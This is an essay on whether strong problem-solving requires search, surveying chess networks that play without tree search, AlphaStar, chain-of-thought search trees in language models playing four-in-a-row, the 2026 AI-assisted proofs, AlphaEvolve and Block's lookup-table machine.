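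Playing the most probable move from a single pass is a stricter test of chess without search than scoring every move separately. The program still picks the move with the largest number, but the network produces all the numbers in one calculation about one position. If that counted as search, so would any device's choice of the strongest of several signals. Chessformer reaches a rating of 2374 this way, higher than the program that scores every move with the older network, so strong chess doesn't depend on evaluating the candidates one by one.

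Ruoss and colleagues found that small networks solved more puzzles when they learned to score moves (83%) than when they learned only to pick the best one (66%). But scoring every move also gives a network about 29 times as many training examples. When they trained both kinds on equal amounts of data, much of the difference disappeared.

### How strong is "grandmaster"?

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, warn that the evidence doesn't justify calling these networks "grandmaster" level, and prefer "master". Players of the same strength have higher ratings on chess websites than in tournaments, and the 2895 rating came from online blitz. Nobody has tested the networks against people in long games, where a human opponent has time to calculate.

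They also criticise the label in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which examines one of Leela's policy networks. That network won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100, the only published result against a person outside Lichess. Five games can't show much. Against a 2100 player, a 2500 player would expect to score 91% and a 2300 player 76%. Ignoring draws, the 2500 player would win five in a row about 62% of the time and the 2300 player about 25%, so the result favours grandmaster strength (2500) over 2300 by only about two and a half to one.

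Miłosz and colleagues also tested the same network on longer calculations. They gave it thousands of positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move the network played preserved the mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved in single passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Part of the decline occurs because a longer mate gives the network more chances to make a mistake. The first move also becomes harder to find. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If the resulting positions are as hard as those in the mate-in-four test, the network must get the first move right in about 75% of the mate-in-five problems (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. One would expect this decline in a network that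 chooses each move in a fixed number of steps.

But puzzles are a poor guide to general strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, and its score on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%. It also became about 260 Elo points weaker and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Most positions in a real game have no spectacular solution, and a player who always looks for one will often make the position worse.

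### More training or more time per move

A programmer can devote a fixed amount of computation to training or to search during play. *CHSM8* (2026) shows that training can replace search. Another recent program, ChessLFM, gains about 310 rating points from search but takes 30 times as long per move. Three CHSM8 networks, using only one pass per move, score between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with search, so different training made up for the extra time.

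Whether search or a single pass through a network is the better choice depends partly on how often the program will play, because the computation used for training is spread over all its games. Search lets a program calculate more in difficult positions, as Kasparov could when he played several opponents at once, whereas a single pass takes the same amount of calculation for an obvious recapture as for a mate in five.

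### Looking ahead inside the network

A program without a tree search might still look ahead inside its network. Leela's policy network has 15 layers that run in order, and each updates a list of numbers for every square of the board. Some of these layers could work out the consequences of future moves, although nobody programmed them to do so.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead in positions that should require it. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 to choose the knight move, even though it only has to output that move.

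In their first test, they altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela's choice of move changed a great deal but the smaller network's hardly did. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it again on the original with the numbers for one square in one layer copied from the altered version. If Leela then gave the correct move a much lower probability, it must have been using what those numbers represented.

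The square where the player's next piece would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square that had changed and the one where the first move lands, replacing the numbers for the most important other square was equivalent to a reduction only to about 37%.

In their second test, Jenner and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. One head in a late layer often carried information from the landing square of the future move back to the landing square of the immediate move. The researchers set this one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall in the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%.

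The researchers also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the network's internal numbers and predict the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on an untrained network with random numbers, so it must have found most of the information in the trained network rather than solving the puzzles itself.

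Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They don't show exactly how the network finds those moves. It may have learned to recognise a familiar combination as a whole, including its final move, much as a chess master does. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network had solved, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The researchers did not test whether it compares several lines of play, "what one might call *search*".

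Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question in the same network. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to have represented both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though a probe could detect the most distant ones only weakly. The results varied a lot with the type of position. Seven plies is close to the planning depth of people who played four-in-a-row, but the games and methods are too different for a direct comparison.

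These findings are relevant to the argument on LessWrong over whether AlphaZero's policy network searches. In Leela's similar network, a single pass seems to include some look-ahead and perhaps some comparison of alternatives, which supports the commenter, who was sure that AlphaZero's network does search. But the pass has a fixed length, and nobody has found anything in it like the hundreds of lines that the tree search examines. Extra layers might allow a longer internal calculation, so Ruoss and colleagues tested whether small networks of a fixed total size would play better with more layers. The benefit levelled off at about 16 layers.

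### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

A network can also compute the right move and play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a way to read the move that the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped after any given layer. Most of the playing strength appears near the end of the calculation. In a tournament between the shortened versions, the one that stopped after layer 11 was rated 1117, and the complete network was rated 2268.

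Yet the shortened versions solved some puzzles that the complete network got wrong. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the final one. Some of these moves gave immediate checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten" and collected 8,648 difficult ones, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

A weak player sometimes finds a good move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Future moves again affected the choice of move, and a probe could read the player's next move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The complete network also gave the later winning moves a probability above 50% once the first had been played, so it had most of what it needed to solve the puzzle.

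About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. In the last few layers, the network gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This caution is sensible in most games, where giving up a queen usually loses, but the late layers seem to apply it too widely.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers near its output so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting solved 519 more but failed 129 that the network had solved before. This shows that caution caused many of the errors, but not that the network would win more games without it. A puzzle always has a winning move, whereas sacrificing pieces as freely in ordinary positions would often be a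 mistake.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move that the policy network chose. A program that compared the two resulting positions would have avoided most of these mistakes. With enough search, the full Leela program finds the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the right move. The policy network was trained on searches of this kind, but its training examples probably didn't include these particular positions. Search during play therefore extends the calculation and also checks a rule of thumb against the current position.

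### AlphaStar

Vendrov's example of great ability without search was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so a computer checking a billion per second would need about three billion years to check them all.

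AlphaStar plays StarCraft II without tree search. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its policy network, which takes in everything AlphaStar has observed since the start of the game. The network builds each action in parts, choosing what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next.

AlphaStar first learned to predict what people did in recorded games, which made it better than 84% of human players. Then it played against other versions of itself for 44 days, and training made it more likely to repeat actions that led to wins. A program that plays only itself can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, by learning to beat its latest strategy and forgetting how to beat an earlier one. DeepMind therefore set up a league. The main players had to beat everyone, including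 older versions, while other players only had to find weaknesses in the main ones or in the league as a whole. The league created almost 900 players. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server.

The recorded games were essential. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system with no prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies among so many possibilities. A player who has learned to fight with ground troops will usually do worse when first trying aircraft, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions that make aircraft effective. People had already worked out such strategies and passed them on, and AlphaStar started from their results, much as each student in the wheel experiment started from someone else's wheels.

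AlphaStar's human opponents didn't know they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that their tests did not measure how well people could exploit its habits over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who admired its play, said he could still spot some weaknesses. Its final ratings also came from only 30 games for each of the game's three sides, played after the last stage of training.

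AlphaStar is better evidence than chess that a program can reach a high level without tree search, since it used none in play or training. But the results for Leela suggest that AlphaStar may still have weighed alternatives before acting. Its network also has a memory, which could carry a partial plan from one step to the next. Vinyals and colleagues tested how well AlphaStar played, but not whether it represented future actions.

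### What the engineers removed

All these programs choose their moves without searching first, but their skill still came from trial and error.

| Program | Calculation before a move | Trial and error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | A score for each legal move | 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations |
| Chessformer, policy alone | One pass | Games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move |
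| AlphaStar | One network step | 44 days of league play, after learning from human games |

A network that plays in a single pass can depend on an enormous amount of search done earlier to generate its training games. The AlphaZero networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested had learned from 44 million games. Even at only 50 moves per game and 100 evaluations per move, those games would have required 220 billion evaluations. Monroe and colleagues say that generating such games takes far more computation than any other part of training, so they reused games that Leela had already played. In early experiments, they found that it made almost no difference whether the games came from an older type of network or from Chessformer itself. They concluded that the strength of the player with search mattered far more than the type of network guiding it.

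Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further without any search. They had it play itself, using a single pass through the network per move, and adjusted it according to the results. Its best version gained about 17 Elo points over some 2,000 rounds of training, with a margin of error of about 8. But the network had already learned from Leela's searches, so this small gain can't show how far such training would go from a random start.

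These networks play well in positions that nobody has searched, so they are much more than lists of stored answers, but their goal is fixed. The chess networks take in a position but not the rules. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose every piece won, the networks would choose moves just as confidently, and most of those moves would be wrong until someone retrained them. The people who judged 121 unfamiliar games could read a new way to win and start choosing moves that suited it.

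## Language models: reasoning in text and the proofs of 2026

The chess networks could play only for checkmate, but a language model takes its goal in words, so anyone can describe a new game to it and ask for a move, or state a theorem and ask for a proof. This brings language models much closer to general problem-solving. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read it and count the options it mentions.

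### Answering at once or writing first

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers, much as Leela's policy network does with a chess position. A model that answers at once has to work out the answer in very few passes. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it gets another pass for every token, and each pass can use the text produced by earlier passes.

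Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers that add up to 29 and have a product of 198. A model might write that 9 × 22 is 198, notice that 9 and 22 add up to 31, go back, and try 11 × 18, which works. This is candidate search in the narrow sense, because the model proposed a pair, checked it, rejected it and tried another. But it could also use the formula for such problems,

(29 ± √(29² − 4 × 198)) / 2

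and get 18 and 11 without a single wrong guess. Both chains of thought solve the problem, but only the first one searches, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor sign of how much searching it contains.

Reasoning in text before answering can help a language model a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could answer with or without extended reasoning. By Anthropic's figures, it solved 23.3% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition without it and 61.3% with it. On a test of following instructions, which needs fewer steps, its score rose only from 90.8% to 93.2%. These figures don't show whether the gains came from search or from other uses of the text, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A third condition clearly did involve search among candidate solutions. The model worked on each competition problem many times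 in parallel and submitted one selected answer, which raised its score to 80%.

Models also learn to reason through trial and error. A company gives its model many problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to each, and training makes it more likely to write text like the solutions that succeeded. Even a chain of thought that goes straight to the answer may therefore depend on thousands of failed attempts during training.

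### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some planning happens before a model writes anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word, even though "green" didn't rhyme.

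The model had evidently picked an ending and then written towards it. It also had two candidate words available at once, much as Leela's network seems to represent more than one line of play. But nobody showed that it had composed a line for each word and compared them. "Rabbit" may have come up as the obvious rhyme in a couplet about a carrot, just as a fire commander's first response comes to mind without alternatives. The couplet is good evidence that the model can look ahead to a goal, but not that it compares ways to reach one, which is a separate ability.

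### Search trees from 9,696 chains of thought

When a model writes out several options, they may not affect its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to estimate people's planning depth. Models' training data probably contains much less about this game than about chess, so they are less able to rely on memory. Each of 27 models played every other model four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, which had produced 9,696 chains of thought.

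Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to convert each chain of thought into a tree. Suppose the text contained a move in the centre with two possible replies, then a move near the edge with no replies. The tree would have a branch two plies deep for the first move and a branch one ply deep for the second. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to include only moves that the text named, and checked its work against trees that people had extracted by hand.

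Models with larger trees tended to win more games. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two settings, and at the higher one it wrote more, produced larger trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that search improves play, because the model was otherwise identical. However, a longer chain of thought also gives a model more room for other work, such as reading the board correctly, so the extra candidates may not explain all of the improvement.

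The trees were shallow. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, so many chains of thought stopped before the opponent's first reply. People playing the same game are estimated to look four to six plies ahead, but the two figures are hard to compare. The human estimate comes from a model fitted to people's moves, whereas the language models' depth counts only the moves they named and excludes any look-ahead inside their layers.

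Chen and colleagues also measured breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. When they used breadth and depth together to predict how often each model won, only breadth helped. But models that considered more moves also tended to look further ahead, so it is hard to separate the two measures with so few models.

### Writing down a reply and ignoring it

To study how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues gave every position a quick score, using the same kinds of features as the study of human players, and compared several rules for choosing based on these scores.

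Suppose a model considers two moves. The first makes a promising line and scores 3, but the text then mentions a strong reply that leaves the model at −2. The second move scores 1 and still scores 1 after the best reply. A player who uses the whole tree picks the second move, because 1 is better than −2. A short-sighted player, who ignores everything after the first move, picks the first, because 3 is better than 1. A third rule mixes the two scores, giving the deeper one a weight γ between 0 and 1:

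V = (1 − γ) × score now + γ × score after the reply

The first move is then worth 3 − 5γ and the second is worth 1, so the player avoids the trap only if γ is more than 0.4. When Chen and colleagues fitted this rule to the language models' moves, γ was close to zero for every model.

The short-sighted rule also predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the earlier study, the full-tree rule predicted people's moves better.

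The trees were still informative because they showed which moves a model had considered. A rule that ignored the trees and scored every legal move made worse predictions. The difference was largest for models that considered only a few moves, since they had excluded most of the alternatives before comparing any. Chess masters also consider few moves, but the patterns they have memorized usually lead them to good ones.

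### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a model's moves without showing what caused them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the chains of thought of three models. They deleted certain paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model and had it choose again. The table shows how often each model then changed its move.

| What the researchers deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
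|---|---|---|---|
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, except for shallow paragraphs about the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, except for shallow and deeper paragraphs about it | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time, so the models had already chosen a move before they stated it. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move had a large effect, so the written reasoning affected the choice. But restoring only the shallow paragraphs, about the move and its immediate consequences, undid nearly all of that effect. Restoring the deeper paragraphs as well changed the result by at most 2.1 percentage points.

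This is strong evidence that the models didn't need the deeper text when they chose a move, but weaker evidence that the deeper text never mattered. A model might follow a line several moves ahead, conclude that the first move is good, and write that conclusion in a paragraph that counts as shallow. Deleting the deeper paragraphs would then leave that conclusion in the text.

The first row of the table also shows that the models chose the same move between about 40% and 68% of the time when the discussion of it was removed. The paragraphs describing the board and its threats remained, so the models may have recognised the move from those or worked it out again in a single pass. In these cases, the models did not need the written comparison of moves to make the choice, though it may have contributed the first time.

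Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models ignore their own look-ahead. The models may be bad at carrying a value back through a long text to the move it belongs to, or may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring deeper lines could be sensible if the models often lose track of the board. A model that updates an imagined board correctly 90% of the time will have the right board after five moves only about 59% of the time. Models also have little reason to leave out text that they won't use, whereas people find thinking tiring and so have a reason to stop when it doesn't help.

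All these results come from one small game. The tournament also predates the strongest models of late 2026, and the analysis leaves out models whose makers hide their full reasoning. By late 2026, language models were doing something much harder than playing four-in-a-row.

### Three days on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial connected to a set of switches, each of which is off (0) or on (1). The dial's reading always stays between 0 and 1. With four switches, it might be

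0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the reading when someone flips the switch, averaged over all the settings. Switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of only 0.01. Switch 1 matters only when switch 2 is on, which is half the time, so its influence is ½ × 0.2², or 0.02. The conjecture is that some switch must have a fairly large influence, no matter how many switches there are. How large depends on how much the reading varies and on how many switches can act together in one term.

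Aaronson and Ambainis cared about this because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" behaves like such a dial. If a few bits of the input always have a large influence, an ordinary computer can read those bits and predict the quantum computer's answer. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

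PSI used its own research system, which ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice along the way.

People had done much of the preparation for the proof, which builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. In August 2026, four researchers at Stanford had already proved a special case of the conjecture's main consequence. After reading the full proof, they wrote that it brought together several lines of earlier work "in a rather magical way". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that some specialists had built whole research programmes around the problem, and thinks people would very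 likely have proved it themselves within some more years.

The proof is good evidence of general problem-solving, because the system was given an unsolved problem and solved it. No one had written the proof down, so the model can't have memorized it, though it may well have memorized the ideas that went into it. It is harder to tell how much candidate search the run involved, because three days is long enough for thousands of short attempts or for a few long ones that each went mostly in the right direction. Aaronson does not know how much the system around the model contributed. It could have done much of the searching by running copies of the model in parallel, comparing their results and sending the best ideas back.

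Failed attempts elsewhere would matter too. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture wasn't among the results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, since he assumed the company had tried it. That release contained 706 significant results, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Getting them from 1,000 attempted problems would suggest a very different kind of ability than getting them from 100,000.

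### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

Two weeks after PSI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The conjecture is that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some simple, well-understood ones. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had earlier proved that the other zeros are never more than 3/8 away from the line.

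A person had a much larger part in this proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how it came about. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he directed Claude to a similar situation in the real one. He writes that Claude then suggested tens of steps that astonished him. One involved linking operations called theta lifts into a chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

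The timeline released with the announcement runs 41 days, from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published a result related to an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, to 16 November, when a more general hypothesis was proved. Stepanov's argument had already settled a simpler related hypothesis. Alpöge had been preparing since he was a student by learning every technique he thought the problem might require. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that, unlike other recent results from AI, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

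The timeline lists the ideas that led to progress. Claude compiled it afterwards, and Alpöge admits that he is only paraphrasing the parts in which Claude was the expert. The timeline may therefore make the steps look tidier than they were, as James Watt's account of the separate condenser may also have done. Alpöge mentions a good deal of confusion, but the successful steps don't show how many others he and Claude tried.

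The size of the proof doesn't show how much search went into it either. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the finished argument, which leaves out the failed attempts. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% as long. Alpöge and Claude seem to have taken the first proof that worked, as a fire commander takes the first acceptable plan, and left others to look for a better one.

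### Why proofs suit this kind of search

The checking was far more thorough than for any of the earlier inventions. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a computer compile every file, list the assumptions behind the main theorems and run every file through Lean's core checker again. A second, independently written checker then checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. All four checks finished without an error the day after the announcement, while Newcomen would have needed years to test an engine as completely.

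A search can achieve more when its results are easy to check, especially if each part can be checked separately, as with the parts of a printing press. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten ideas for each, checking each step separately takes at most 200 tests, while checking complete proofs could take up to 10²⁰. But this only helps if the 20 steps are the right ones, and Alpöge's experience seems to have mattered most in choosing them.

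A reliable checker also lets people accept a proof before they understand it. Experts couldn't make sense of Alpöge's outline, according to Quanta Magazine, and one told the magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof ran to 265 pages within two days, but it still relied on thirteen statements that it put into ordinary mathematical terms but did not fully prove. The students with the wheel also had a working result that they could not fully explain. Unlike them, Alpöge and Claude had to connect a long series of ideas correctly before they had anything that worked.

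Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of the same result without AI, and his draft was more than 900 pages long when Alpöge made his announcement. Mowshowitz reports that, by Masullo's own account, the draft still had problems and was far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, historians may be able to compare what he tried over a long period with what a person and a model tried in six weeks.

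### Evolving programs in the open

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a record of its candidates, so its search is much easier to follow. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described it in a 2025 white paper. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model reads some earlier programs along with their scores and proposes a change. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the changed program and, if it looks promising, stores it as an example for later proposals.

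AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen found a shortcut in 1969 that reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

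Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed or weakened. It did worse when the language model always started from the original program and so could not build on its successes, and also when a smaller language model made all the proposals. AlphaEvolve therefore needs both a way to store and select candidates and a model that proposes good ones. Leela, similarly, plays best with both a good network and a search.

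AlphaEvolve works by evolutionary trial and error, but the changes it tries are not blind, because its language model was trained on a great many programs and proposes changes that have some chance of working. The Cornish engineers also worked by informed trial and error, but they had to wait until a mine needed an engine to test a change, while AlphaEvolve can test a program in seconds or hours.

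AlphaEvolve shows only that a language model can make discoveries as part of an explicit search. It doesn't show that the proofs of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis came from a similar process. PSI's system might keep a population of partial proofs, and Alpöge and Claude might have worked on one line of argument at a time.

### When results are harder to judge

A computer can quickly check whether an answer is right in mathematics and programming, but not in most human problems. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

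Solutions to other problems take longer to check. Suppose a company asks a model to invent a better way to train neural networks and gives it a large budget for experiments. The model can propose changes, test them and compare the results, so it can carry out every step of candidate search. It may still fail because its ideas are poor or because it can't tell which of them work.

It is harder to judge whether a change improved training than whether a proof is correct, because training results vary by chance. If a researcher tests ten changes that make no difference, the best of the ten will, on average, look better than it is by about one and a half times the typical random error. Careful researchers repeat promising experiments, but each repeat uses money that could have funded a new idea. A model that searches for proofs doesn't face this tradeoff, because Lean gives the same result every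 time it checks a proof.

Such a model would also be hard to compare fairly with people. If its task were to match a method that a person had already found, it would be compared with one success from a much larger human effort, without counting the failures. A fairer test would give human experts the same starting point and budget as the model.

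## A table of all answers and a combination lock: what is possible in principle

Every skill described so far depended on trial and error somewhere, but there may be undiscovered ways to get such skills without it. Two imaginary cases help show what is possible: a machine that converses without working anything out, and a lock that nobody can open except by trying codes.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge converses by keyboard with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers would list every conversation in which the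 machine's half makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might all write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds conversations that begin with the three lines so far and types the fourth line of one of them. Block also describes a tidier version, a branching tree with one prepared reply to each remark the judge could make at that point. Neither version compares possible replies, so sensible behaviour doesn't logically require candidate search at the moment of acting. Block thought the same method could control a robot, because its senses need only distinguish a finite number of inputs in a given time.

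The table would be enormous, however. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives 10⁴⁰⁰ for strings of 100 words. Most of these strings are gibberish, so Block assumed only 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a number he called arbitrary. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, that still allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The tree needs fewer entries because only the judge's 50 remarks can vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows longer remarks and arrives at a number with more than 17,000 digits.

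Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence means. That is a fair reply, but the size of the table matters for what a real system could do. A small part of the table would be of little use. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

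Changing the goal would expose a driver who has memorised one route, but it wouldn't expose Block's machine. If the judge asked for the quickest way to the coast and then for the cheapest, the programmers would have prepared good answers to both. During the hour-long test, the machine takes goals from a wide class and returns plans that meet them, so it does general problem-solving without any candidate search. In the wide sense of "search", nothing could match human ability without searching, but only by definition.

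### What filled the table

If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. The programmers would presumably consider several replies before choosing one, as other writers do, so their search would replace the machine's. But amortising that search saves work only if the stored answers are used often enough, and the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, of which each judge would use only one.

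McDermott suggests a way to make the table without people writing the replies. Suppose someone already has a program that models a mind and runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its knowledge and replying. Another program could work through every possible sequence of remarks and replace the loop with fixed instructions for what to say in each case. For an hour's conversation, the result would be Block's table. The original program's work, including any searching it did, would still have to be done for every possible conversation.

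Block also mentions that the table could come into existence by cosmic accident, without anyone having searched, so search beforehand isn't logically necessary either. But if only 10¹⁵ of the 10⁸⁰ strings make sense, a random 20-word reply has one chance in 10⁶⁵ of making sense, and even less chance of fitting the conversation. In practice, a good table has to come from some process that selects good replies.

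### Is the machine intelligent?

Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he called psychologism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that philosophers generally agree such a machine would not be intelligent.

Daniel Dennett suggested saving the behavioural definition by adding Newell and Simon's condition that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition might also exclude people, since human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

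McDermott objects that his conversion preserves behaviour at every stage, and that intelligence does not obviously disappear at any of them. If the original program had beliefs, he argues, the table might have them too. This challenges the view that the table is obviously mindless, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's reasoning differently, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

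Choi says a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its answers, and knows if a fixed description can cover more and more cases. The rules for long multiplication, for example, fit on a page and work for numbers of any length. By this test, a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a larger circuit. That is an odd result for a circuit that never makes a mistake, but the test explains why a rule can succeed where a table becomes impossibly large. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than tables because they can combine patterns from their training data in new ways as well as recite it.

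Whether or not Block's machine deserves to be called intelligent, it can do the same things, and its replies are just as useful to the person who asked.

### A lock with and without clicks

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. If the owner chose one at random and the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a thief who never repeats a code needs about 5,000 tries on average. The order of the guesses makes no difference, so a genius would do no better than a child. Only information about the code helps, such as a hint that it is a year in the twentieth century, which leaves 100 possibilities.

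Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, then go on to the next. The thief needs at most 40 tries, and 22 on average.

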